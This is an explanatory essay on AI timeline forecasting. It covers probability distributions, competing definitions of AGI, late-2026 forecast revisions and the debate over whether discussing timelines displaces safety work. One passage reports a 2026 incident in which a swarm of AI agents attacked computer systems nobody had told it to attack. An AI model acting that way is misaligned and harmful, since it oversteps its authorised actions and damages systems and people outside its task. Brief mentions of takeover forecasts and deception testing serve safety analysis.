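# Public discussion of AI timelines: whether it distracts from safety work, and the case for planning for surprise

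## What are AI timelines, and how did they become a public argument?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have long made such estimates, and in the past few years company heads, journalists and politicians have started making them too. Some people in the field think discussing timelines now takes time and attention from practical work that needs doing whatever the date. Others reply that forecasts guide decisions, and that people handle sudden events better when they have expected them and prepared a response.

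A careful timeline is a spread of probabilities over years, and a good deal of the confusion starts when somebody shrinks it to one date. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an invented forecaster divides 100% among the years in which AI might first be able to do any office job:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
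| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 20% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year in this distribution is 2028, but the forecaster still thinks there is a 70% chance that 2028 will end without such a system. The median date, by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2030. The 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, runs from the start of 2028 to the end of 2050. "2028 is the most likely year", "probably not before 2029" and "it could take until 2050" are all fair reports of this one forecast, but a reader who saw them in different newspapers would assume they came from people who disagreed.

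Real forecasts are often lopsided in the same way. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for keeping timelines broad and describes a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a leading figure among those who expect powerful AI soon. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, his peak was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the peak year. The gap between peak and median also explains the title of *AI 2027*, the scenario his group published in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 during the writing, but the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still his peak and because changing it would have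 been annoying.

### Different milestones under one name

Two forecasters can give different years without disagreeing if they are forecasting different events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation; Ord's examples include AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Superintelligence means AI that does nearly everything better than people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, adds that some people count the time until a system exists, others the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and others the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These points could be years apart.

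AGI has the least stable meaning of these terms. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, executives suggested that the release could mark AGI's arrival, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had hedged by also describing AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, still places AGI in the future and defines it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

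Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). The term sets a high bar. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define it and concluded that such a system would have to automate AI research fully or nearly so, and do the same for scientific work that people can do remotely in most relevant fields.

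The strictest definition of AGI in current use comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such AI exists, and gives 2050 as the median year if that happens. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so the unconditional median is later.

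### From private estimates to public forecasts

Before the recent boom, some safety researchers who expected AGI soon preferred not to say so. They worried that an argument that persuaded sceptics AGI was near might also persuade investors, and that a clear list of the abilities machines still lacked could also serve as a research plan. The same worry made it awkward to explain why AGI might be far off.

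Surveys were a safer way to raise the subject because they reported opinions without revealing how to build advanced AI. In *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*, Davey (2017) interviewed Katja Grace, whose project AI Impacts had surveyed 352 AI researchers. Their answers implied a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at almost everything by 2060. A very similar question produced a date 75 years later, which should have been a warning that the answers depend heavily on wording. Grace wanted better estimates so that advanced AI would not take society by surprise, and the idea that forecasting is a form of preparation has been part of the field ever since.

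In October of the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. People sitting alone usually went to report it, while people sitting beside others who ignored the smoke mostly stayed put. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm was useful less as evidence of fire than as a way to let everyone know that everyone else knows, so that nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argued that no event would do this for AGI. Experts would keep calling it decades away until very late, much as Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he flew. Yudkowsky concluded that people who planned to wait for an agreed signal before starting work would never get one.

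ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended the reticence, though it was not that signal. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, and by Ord's account their forecast dates moved about 30% closer in that year. Within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. Leaders of AI laboratories began to name years. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027.

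Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, noticed that this had changed what people mean by "short" and "long" timelines. Before ChatGPT, a person with "short timelines" thought that very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. This was a bold position, and one post from 2016 spent 8,500 words defending a chance of just over 10% by 2036. A person with "long timelines" saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years or so and concluded that preparation was premature. Now the people on the "long" side say 10 or 20 years. Ord's example of a long timeline is Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. By November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, which was 14 years away and would have counted as a short timeline under the old usage. One reader objected that the shift had happened only in the technology circles Toner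 knows, and described a room of computational physicists who laughed when somebody asked whether AI might soon replace them and answered "not in our lifetimes". The objection is fair about who has changed their mind, but Toner's main point still holds, because the old case for ignoring the subject relied on experts seeing no sign of very advanced AI, and fewer of them now say that.

### The forecasts of late 2026

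A report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, set off the latest round of revisions. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that figure at under 4%.

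The group had already revised its forecasts once that year, in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An Automated Coder is AI good enough that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The November forecast is for a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI.

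Over the following weeks, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought the argument to a wide audience. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed the head of the Alignment Research Center, who had recently joined OpenAI's board. He defended his own forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) and brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The figures below are the most recent from each forecaster.

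| Forecaster, 2026 | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, talking to Patel, November | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
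| Kokotajlo, talking to Patel, November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, talking to Patel, November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel, November | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Hassabis, October | Human-level AI across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Amodei, June | "Powerful AI" | Likely if more computing power keeps bringing the same gains for a year or two |
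| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI, strictly defined | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel, April–May | AGI, strictly defined | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Hassabis gave his dates to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*, as 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) noted.

The spread in the table comes partly from real disagreement and partly from differing definitions. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) places the crux between the first two rows. METR's evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research. People with longer timelines have usually doubted that such AI would soon master everything else, for instance because data from other fields is slow to collect. Nothing in the METR report was a reason for someone who held that view in October to give it up.

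Several of the shortest forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development. Lifland and colleagues make this assumption, as does Christiano, although they all want a slowdown. If laboratories or governments do slow down, the predicted dates will pass uneventfully, and the forecasters will look wrong partly because people listened to them.

Forecasters who expected faster progress have generally been more accurate recently. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. In one example of experts underestimating progress, the expert panel predicted the length of software task,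 measured in the hours a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. This is a reason to give the panel's 2050 forecast less weight, but not to discard it, since people can underestimate next year's progress in software and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

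The METR report is the closest thing so far to Yudkowsky's alarm, and it reached a small audience. Forecasters changed their dates within days. Mowshowitz complained that they should have done so months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying about themselves, and Tadepalli thought they had moved their dates too far.

### Three questions that run together

People in these debates often refer to warning shots, which are AI incidents serious enough to reveal a larger danger but not so serious that people can no longer respond. They also refer to policy windows, which are short periods, often after a shock, when large policy changes become possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treated a 2026 incident as a warning shot, without using the term, after a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack. The attack did minimal damage,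 but Amodei thought a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

An argument about AI timelines may be about whether to research them, whether to discuss them publicly, or whether to prepare for sudden events. The case for research depends on whether a better estimate would change what somebody does. The case for public discussion depends on how audiences react to a date and on what the discussion crowds out. Critics of such discussion include Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and Holly Elmore, of the campaign group PauseAI US. The case for preparing depends on how likely and how harmful sudden events are, and on whether planning would help.

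Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without answering yes to the others. A researcher can study timelines closely and keep the results private, as cautious researchers once did. A government can write an emergency plan for a runaway AI system without having an opinion about the year, as governments do for earthquakes. Mowshowitz, who takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously, says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it fails when the crucial events come later. Erdil could agree with both points without changing his median forecast of 2040.

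## Does talking about timelines take effort away from safety work?

Miles Brundage set out the first full version of this criticism in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, while working on AI policy at OpenAI. Impressive new language models and image generators had people in the field debating whether to shorten their timelines. Brundage guessed that they had already spent dozens of person-years on timelines, possibly hundreds or thousands. He had written forecasts himself and thought some people should continue, but he suspected that another piece of timeline work would be worth much less than the early ones.

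His main reason was that the early work had succeeded. Surveys, books and reports on timelines had been meant partly to show that AGI was a respectable subject, and by 2022 there was plenty of evidence for that. AI researchers had said in surveys that AGI this century was plausible. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously, and several government reports had mentioned it without dismissing it. Brundage thought that people who weren't persuaded by this evidence wouldn't be persuaded by slightly better evidence either. This didn't worry him much, because governments make policy without a consensus all the time.

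Brundage also said that in about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped much, once people took AI seriously at all. He admitted that this was weak evidence, since he was reporting a lack of examples. He also claimed that most of the useful actions do not depend on dates, and that foreseeing advances had helped OpenAI only a little.

Brundage trusted his argument about reputation least and offered it only as a tie-breaker. If a movement invests heavily in guessing an unknowable date while existing AI systems need attention, outsiders may see it as a group of speculators. One reader, who thought timeline research was even less useful than Brundage did, still rejected the argument, saying that people who adjust their behaviour for such a small risk will end up hiding many of their honest views.

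Events since 2022 fit part of this account. The big shift in expert and public forecasts came after ChatGPT, which people could try for themselves, and no survey had changed opinion nearly as much. But the shift also shows that there was still a lot of persuading to do in 2022.

The evidence that would change Brundage's mind included several past cases in which people had sensibly changed their plans because of timeline work, in ways that the evidence available in 2022 could not have justified. Realistic examples of different dates leading to very different policies would also count, as would signs that timeline work leads to other valuable work. He conceded one example almost immediately, after a reader argued that the right amount to spend on some very expensive projects depends on the chance of AGI within ten years. Brundage replied that if he rewrote the essay, he would probably mention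 funding a favoured AI laboratory as a prominent counterexample.

### The complaint about talk

Brundage was mostly worried about research on timelines. Three years later, Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, criticized the discussion of them. She argued that people in the field had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and that they should be working on solutions. In her view, people enjoy discussing timelines because it feels like a game in which they can have the right answer. She doubted that they still knew what they were counting down to, since she thought AI had more or less reached AGI already. She also argued that newcomers could find the talk very frightening and get little help in deciding what to do.

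The post is milder than its title. Elmore objected to the stream of small revisions to timelines and the hours of discussion that follow each one. She accepted that a good estimate can be worth making, both to guide one's own work and to reach the public, and gave *AI 2027* as an example. She later confirmed that she had tried to exempt that project from the criticism because its team was doing much more than naming a date. She also told Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers and AI, that planning a career was one of the better reasons to think about timelines, although in her experience career advice was also one of the places where people overdid it.

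Elmore's view that timelines matter little depends partly on her view of what should be done about AI. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing frontier AI models, and a pause is her main example of a "timeline-robust" intervention, meaning one worth pursuing across a wide range of arrival dates. If a pause is the right policy today, a new forecast will rarely change what its supporters should do. People who think a pause is unwise or unachievable have to choose among other projects, and may have more use for forecasts.

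Her claim that "we already know what we need to know" drew the most direct reply. Trevor Levin, who makes grants at the large funder Coefficient Giving, agreed that people plan too rigidly around a median year, but he objected to the word "we". People who have read about AI for years may expect very powerful systems within the decade, he argued, but most people do not, including most of those who might make the most important decisions. Levin added that data-backed forecasts had already drawn the attention of people in governments who would otherwise have been busy with other problems. Todd similarly said he aimed his own articles at readers who had never encountered the arguments for short timelines. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, doubted that even Levin's employer was convinced, given how much it was still spending on things other than AI.

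The reply also counts against Brundage's claim that the persuading was mostly over, but it needs evidence that governments did pay attention. Some emerged in 2026, during a dispute over forecasting in general. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked trader on the prediction site Manifold, argued that after nearly $100 million of charitable spending nobody could point to clearly better decisions. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute answered that the institute had given presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office and Britain's science and technology department, advised senior US national security officials, and been cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. This shows that some officials listen to forecasters. It is much weaker evidence that a forecast of when AGI will arrive changed a government's decision, because many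 of the details are confidential and much of the work concerned other questions, such as whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

After Levin's reply, Elmore agreed that not everyone knew enough about the risk, but said the two of them disagreed about who needs to learn about it and how. She expected politicians to become more receptive once the public was worried. She thought timelines were a poor way to create useful worry, because they cause panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the danger. Levin answered that a specific forecast can also calm people who have a vague sense that disaster is inevitable and nothing can be done, and that timeline models sometimes give later dates than the rumours at AI companies. Neither had data on how newcomers react.

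A November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong took the criticism further. Its author argued that it makes no difference whether superintelligence arrives in five years or 20, as long as it arrives within one's lifetime, which the author took to mean before 2080. Nobody knows how to build something smarter than people without endangering them, and work on the problem can start today. The author had also noticed that laypeople who doubted a specific short forecast would often accept "in your lifetime" and agree that AI safety was worth worrying about.

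This argument is reasonable on whether to care about the problem, but it is a poor guide to what to do next. One reader replied that dates matter once someone has decided to work on the problem, because they determine which work can be finished in time. Another said that if superintelligence is far enough away, people could first use gene editing or brain implants to make some humans more intelligent, and let them solve the safety problem. The author accepted much of this, calling the argument a first approximation and granting that more specific timelines matter a lot for most, perhaps all, technical work. This brings the author close to Brundage's position that people need to take the possibility seriously and can do so without an exact year.

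### What displacement would require

These critics could all be right that people talk about timelines too much without the talk costing the field any safety work. The stronger claim, displacement, is that timelines take time and attention which would otherwise have gone to safety. For this to be true, four things have to hold:

- People can transfer the effort from timelines to safety work.
- The last hour they spend on timelines is worth less than an hour of safety work.
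- If they stopped, they would spend the freed hour on safety work.
- Timeline talk does not bring in enough people and plans to make up for what it costs.

Levin said he might agree with Elmore if the talent, money and attention going into timeline models could be moved to other things, though he was not sure.

Money is the easiest of these to move, but forecasting doesn't receive much of it. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on the Manifold trader's post. That was less than 1.6% of the more than $1 billion that the organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed that year. The fund also paid for forecasting platforms, tools and tournaments on other subjects, so the share for AI timelines was smaller still. Another commenter estimated that forecasting receives perhaps $10 million a year of the money available for AI and other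 long-term causes. That figure includes *AI 2027* and METR, whose measurements are useful for safety testing as well as forecasting. At an assumed cost of $200,000 per researcher, $10 million would pay for 50 people.

Fifty people would be a noticeable addition to a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research. This is probably an undercount, as one reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations. Nobody has counted how many of these people work on timelines, and the guesses at the total effort are too vague to help. If Brundage's "dozens" of working years meant 50, that would be about two and a half weeks' work for the whole field at its 2025 size, or nearly two years' work if his "thousands" meant 2,000. The Manifold trader also estimated thousands of years,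 but for forecasting on every subject, including hours people spent betting for fun.

Some forecasters can clearly do other work. Joel Becker, another former top trader on Manifold, joined METR and helped to run its well-known studies of how much AI speeds people up. Time spent in casual conversation is harder to redirect to safety work. When one commenter asked another where people discussed timelines unnecessarily, Elmore answered that they did so on Twitter, on the forum she was writing on and at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first commenter pointed out that much of the discussion in those places has no bearing on decisions, whatever the subject. People at a party probably wouldn't have spent that time on safety research anyway.

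A comparison of timelines work with safety work should also consider the value of an additional hour of each, rather than an average hour. The first good survey of AI researchers may have been worth more than almost anything else the field could have done that year, while the twentieth may be worth very little. An additional hour of safety work can also be worth less than the average, because a forecaster who switches to an unfamiliar kind of technical research will at first produce less in an hour than an experienced researcher does. No study has compared the two kinds of work, so the evidence is informed opinion, most of it about forecasting in general.

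That opinion is fairly sceptical that extra precision helps. A commenter on the trader's post, who works for the grant-maker Founders Pledge and has an excellent forecasting record, knew of no important institution that could usefully respond to a 63% forecast differently from a 65% one. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its research has been useful but wrote that it had had far less impact than he had long hoped. Neel Nanda, replying to Elmore, thought it mattered whether AGI was two, five or 20 years away, or much further off, but that finer distinctions often didn't matter. Another of her readers passed on a complaint that timeline models put great effort into secondary estimates, when the answer largely depends on a few assumptions, such as whether AI can speed up its own development without more hardware. On this view, researchers should study those assumptions directly.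 That would still be timeline research, but it would also be relevant to safety policy.

A piece of timeline work can also take very little time. Few people have recorded how long theirs took, but the organiser of a 2026 survey of AI forecasts reported setting it up in 18 hours, in the LessWrong discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. A survey that takes so little time can be worth doing even if its benefits are small.

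The least certain part of the displacement argument is what people would do with the time they saved. The closest thing to a test is the closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund. In a February 2026 update to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, Coefficient Giving warned applicants that it was winding the fund down and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund closed on March 30, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. The Manifold trader welcomed the closure but still expected the organisation to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. So at least some of the money is staying in forecasting, but Coefficient Giving did not say in its closure notice where the rest would go.

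There is no data on whether conversations about timelines displace safety work, and Elmore's explanation makes that claim harder to believe. If people discuss timelines because it is an enjoyable game, many who stop will replace it with another. The trader, who had played at the highest level, also compared forecasting to board games, but said that nobody claims to be improving the world by learning board game strategy. Elmore would like people to call their elected representatives, but talking less about dates will not by itself lead them to call.

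Timelines research therefore seems more likely than casual talk to take effort away from safety work, because its grants and full-time researchers could move there. Some of what that research produces is useful, though. Much of the casual talk is probably useless, but if people stopped, they would not spend most of that time on safety work.

### People and plans that timeline talk brings in

In the 2022 essay, Brundage recalled that he first got involved in AI partly because he was confused and intrigued by how widely people's timelines varied. The safety field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, while talk of short timelines was becoming much more common, so the talk evidently did not stop the field from growing. But ChatGPT appeared in the same period, and nobody can tell from these totals whether the field would have grown faster or more slowly with less discussion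 of timelines.

There is better evidence that discussing timelines prompts people to plan. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, asked *What's the short timeline plan?*. His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027 with no loss of ability. He imagined a company telling him that it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would carry out his plan if it caused no more than three months' delay. He did not think he had a good enough answer, or that anybody had published one. He wanted the companies to publish detailed plans, leaving out anything secret, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He also suggested that a funder offer a prize for the best plan, judged by an expert panel.

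Because Hobbhahn's plan allowed only two or three years, he assumed no major scientific breakthroughs in safety, no big change in governance, and researchers working with improved versions of existing tools. He then separated the measures he considered indispensable from those that could wait. In the comments on *What’s the short timeline plan*, readers added some of what he had left out. One objected that the post assumed governments would not react in time, and outlined a plan in which the US government would supervise AGI development much more closely and restrain the race between companies. Others proposed an international treaty, or argued that any plan should explain what people will do with a safe superintelligence once they have one. Hobbhahn encouraged them to write a full version centred on governments, saying he had found writing his own post "a good exercise for prioritization".

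This is the kind of link from timelines to other useful work that Brundage had asked to see, although it is a list of proposals rather than a change in what a company does. It also gives some support to Brundage's view of precision. Hobbhahn argued that a plan was necessary if his dates were merely plausible, with a probability of more than about 10%, so readers did not need to share his median. A model that moved the figure from 30% to 35% would have added nothing to his case. Readers seemed to want plans at least as much as predictions. In the first days of that January, LessWrong users gave Hobbhahn's post 228 points and 29 comments, and a roundup of AI predictions 115 points and 2 comments. Two posts are too few to generalise from, and there is no count of how much of the forum's attention goes to timelines overall.

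At about the same time, the organiser of several small workshops on short timelines published advice titled "Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines". It drew on around 50 participants, although most of the thinking was the organiser's own. The advice assumed a median of 2027 and deliberately did not defend it. It described how three years might go, listed things that humanity would need in order to survive and did not yet have, and ended with actions the organiser considered robustly good. The organiser hoped to help readers who had just shortened their timelines after seeing o3, a new OpenAI model, and might be feeling disoriented.

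The workshop participants were similar to the people Elmore was worried about, who were frightened by a date and unsure what to do, and the workshops used that date to help them list actions. What the participants did afterwards is unknown. Most people who attend a workshop on short AGI timelines have already heard of AI safety, so the workshops are better evidence that discussing timelines helps people make plans than that it recruits anyone.

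Some organisations did change course. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, narrowed its focus in 2025 to helping the transition to AGI go well, partly because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible. This comes close to the kind of case Brundage asked for. The evidence of 2022, that AGI was plausible this century, would have justified giving AI a high priority, but it would have been a weak reason for a general careers organisation to put most of its new effort into AI within a year. People elsewhere were coming to the same judgment, but other things were changing too. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, LintzA (2025) urged people working on AI governance to rethink their plans, and listed shorter timelines first among the reasons, along with Donald Trump's return to the presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek and huge spending on data centres. A person who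 changed jobs that spring could have done so for any of these reasons.

The largest audience came from 80,000 Hours' 34-minute video about the forecast *AI 2027*. The team expected at most 50,000 views, and the video had 8.9 million by December 2025, according to Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*. It took about 450 hours of staff time, or about 11 weeks' work for one person, and cost roughly $160,000 in all. The team's next video, about an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views. The first video had been out for three months longer and told a more dramatic story, so the difference in views doesn't cleanly measure the appeal of timelines. But the first video also brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers. If even a few dozen of them eventually work on AI safety,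 they will spend many times more hours on it than the video took to make.

Nobody knows whether any of them will. Messinger had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what they did. He guessed that an hour of viewing was worth 1/300 to 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website. Elmore had complained that too many messages about AI safety announce that superintelligence is coming and leave the audience to work out the rest. The video team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but had not yet decided what to ask them to do.

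## Which decisions depend on when powerful AI arrives?

Brundage claimed that most of the necessary actions do not depend on when AGI arrives, and he listed several. He wanted AI developers to agree on norms for publishing research, assess the risks of their systems more rigorously, and talk to each other so that they didn't all reinvent the same safety measures. He also wanted competent, well-intentioned people to join AI companies and governments, serious regulation to begin, and basic research on safety and policy to continue. He accepted that someone who expects AGI in one year should act differently from someone who expects it in 100, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same within a more reasonable range.

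Everything on this list seems worth doing whether powerful AI arrives in 2028, in 2050 or at any time in between. Much of it also helps now, because a company that learns to assess today's systems makes them safer and gets practice for the next ones. One of Elmore's readers made a similar point about policy. If AI is going to cause 90% unemployment or threaten human survival, the necessary laws are the same whether it does so in five years or seven, although the politics of passing them may differ.

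An action that makes sense whenever powerful AI arrives can still raise a question of timing. Elmore thinks a pause in AI development is the right policy at any date. A reader asked her about an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who worries that pushing for a pause too early may spoil the chance of getting one later, when AI is improving very fast and a pause would matter most. If Shulman is right, campaigners need some idea of how close that moment is. Elmore replied that trying to time the campaign was overly clever, and that a movement gains influence by using it. Another reader supported her with evidence that US presidents tend to get more out of Congress after they have already had a win there. So two people who both want a pause may disagree about whether they need a forecast, depending on how they think political influence works.

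### Choices that change with the date

Levin, the grant-maker who objected to Elmore's "we already know what we need to know", listed several decisions that he thought better timelines would improve. For example, if the current US administration will be in charge when the most important choices about AI come up, people who want to influence those choices have to persuade it. Another commenter applied this to careers, arguing that a person who plans to specialise in one party should lean further towards the Republicans the more likely transformative AI is to arrive before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. If it arrives later, the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency, and expertise in their politics could be worth more.

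Levin's other examples were about when to spend time and money. Donors have several reasons to save their money and give later, but these are much weaker if the key decisions are only a few years away. A doctorate builds expertise but takes someone away from direct work for some years. Research on today's models is most useful if the first very powerful models work in a similar way, which is more likely if they arrive soon.

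The reader who persuaded Brundage to concede an exception was thinking of very large sums. Suppose a project would be worth $10 billion if AGI arrived within ten years, and nothing otherwise. A donor should pay at most $1 billion for it if the chance of AGI in that time is 10%, and at most $2 billion if the chance is 20%. If the project costs $1.5 billion, whether to fund it depends on the forecast. The reader's real examples included funding an AI laboratory, chip production and US political campaigns, any of which could use up billions of dollars a year. Brundage thought the laboratory example depended less on timelines than it seemed. A friendly laboratory could improve the industry's norms even if AGI took a long time, and if funding one was a mistake, that was probably because it would speed up the race.

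Timelines also affect how much to spend on things other than AI. Another reader pointed out that a technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its importance for someone whose median estimate for AGI is 20 years away.

A longer reply to Brundage, published soon after ChatGPT's release, divided strategies according to whether AGI would come before or after 2030. If it came before, the reply recommended working with the companies already trying to build AGI, of which there were fewer than 15, and recruiting senior researchers or young people who could contribute within a few years. Governments would probably be too slow to help much. If AGI came later, it favoured recruiting students, building a safety community in China and working with governments. It also gave the example of a funder who has found good but not ideal founders for an organisation. The funder can wait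 for better ones if there are ten or more years left, but if there are only five, the delay may do more harm than better founders would make up for.

A commenter objected to asking what people with a "five-year timeline" should do, because nobody should have a timeline in that sense. Moving the median of a broad distribution by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given date by only a few percentage points, which is rarely a good reason for a new strategy. The reply's main author agreed that large funders should plan for the full range of dates, but thought this was too much to ask of individuals and small organisations, who would do better to pick a year and try to solve their part of the problem by then.

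### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information to someone is how much better they expect to choose with it than without it. A forecast can therefore be interesting, accurate and well researched but worth nothing to a person who would make the same choice either way.

A fast project yields 10 units of benefit no matter when AI arrives. A slow project yields 25 units if AI takes more than five years to arrive, and nothing if it arrives sooner. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives within five years, the slow project yields 25 × (1 − *p*) units on average, which is more than the fast project's 10 as long as *p* is below 60%.

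Somebody who puts the chance of early arrival at 20% should therefore choose the slow project, which yields 20 units on average. Finding out for certain whether AI will come early would change their choice only if the answer was yes. They put the chance of that at 20%, and they would then switch projects and get 10 units instead of nothing. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 20% of 10, or 2 units on average.

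Real research never provides perfect knowledge. Suppose a study would move the estimate from 20% to either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. The slow project would then yield either 22.5 or 17.5. Both figures are above 10, so even an excellent study could not change the choice and would have no value for this decision.

At a 60% chance of early arrival, both projects yield 10 on average. A chooser who knew when AI would arrive would get 10 in the 60% of cases where it comes early and 25 in the other 40%. This averages 16, so the knowledge is worth 6. Even a study that only moved the estimate to 50% or 70% would now be worth something. At 50% the chooser takes the slow project and gets 12.5 on average, and at 70% the chooser takes the fast one and gets 10. The average of the two is 11.25, so the study is worth 1.25.

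| Chance of arrival within five years | Fast project | Slow project | With perfect knowledge | Value of perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 40% | 10 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 13 | 3 |

This arithmetic supports Brundage for anyone whose estimate is far from the point where the best choice changes. If most of his own policy choices were like this, that would explain why better forecasts would rarely have helped him. His critics are right about people close to that point, for whom information can be worth more than half as much as the project itself. The point differs between decisions, so a forecast that is useless to a regulator may be very useful to a student choosing a degree.

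Elmore thinks that someone who changes plans after every small revision has probably chosen a plan that is too fragile. In the example, the slow project is better at 59% and the fast one at 61%, but the difference is only a quarter of a unit either way. A person who abandons half-finished work because of such a revision will usually lose more than they gain. They can ignore small revisions, even when the choice is close, and save their attention for large ones.

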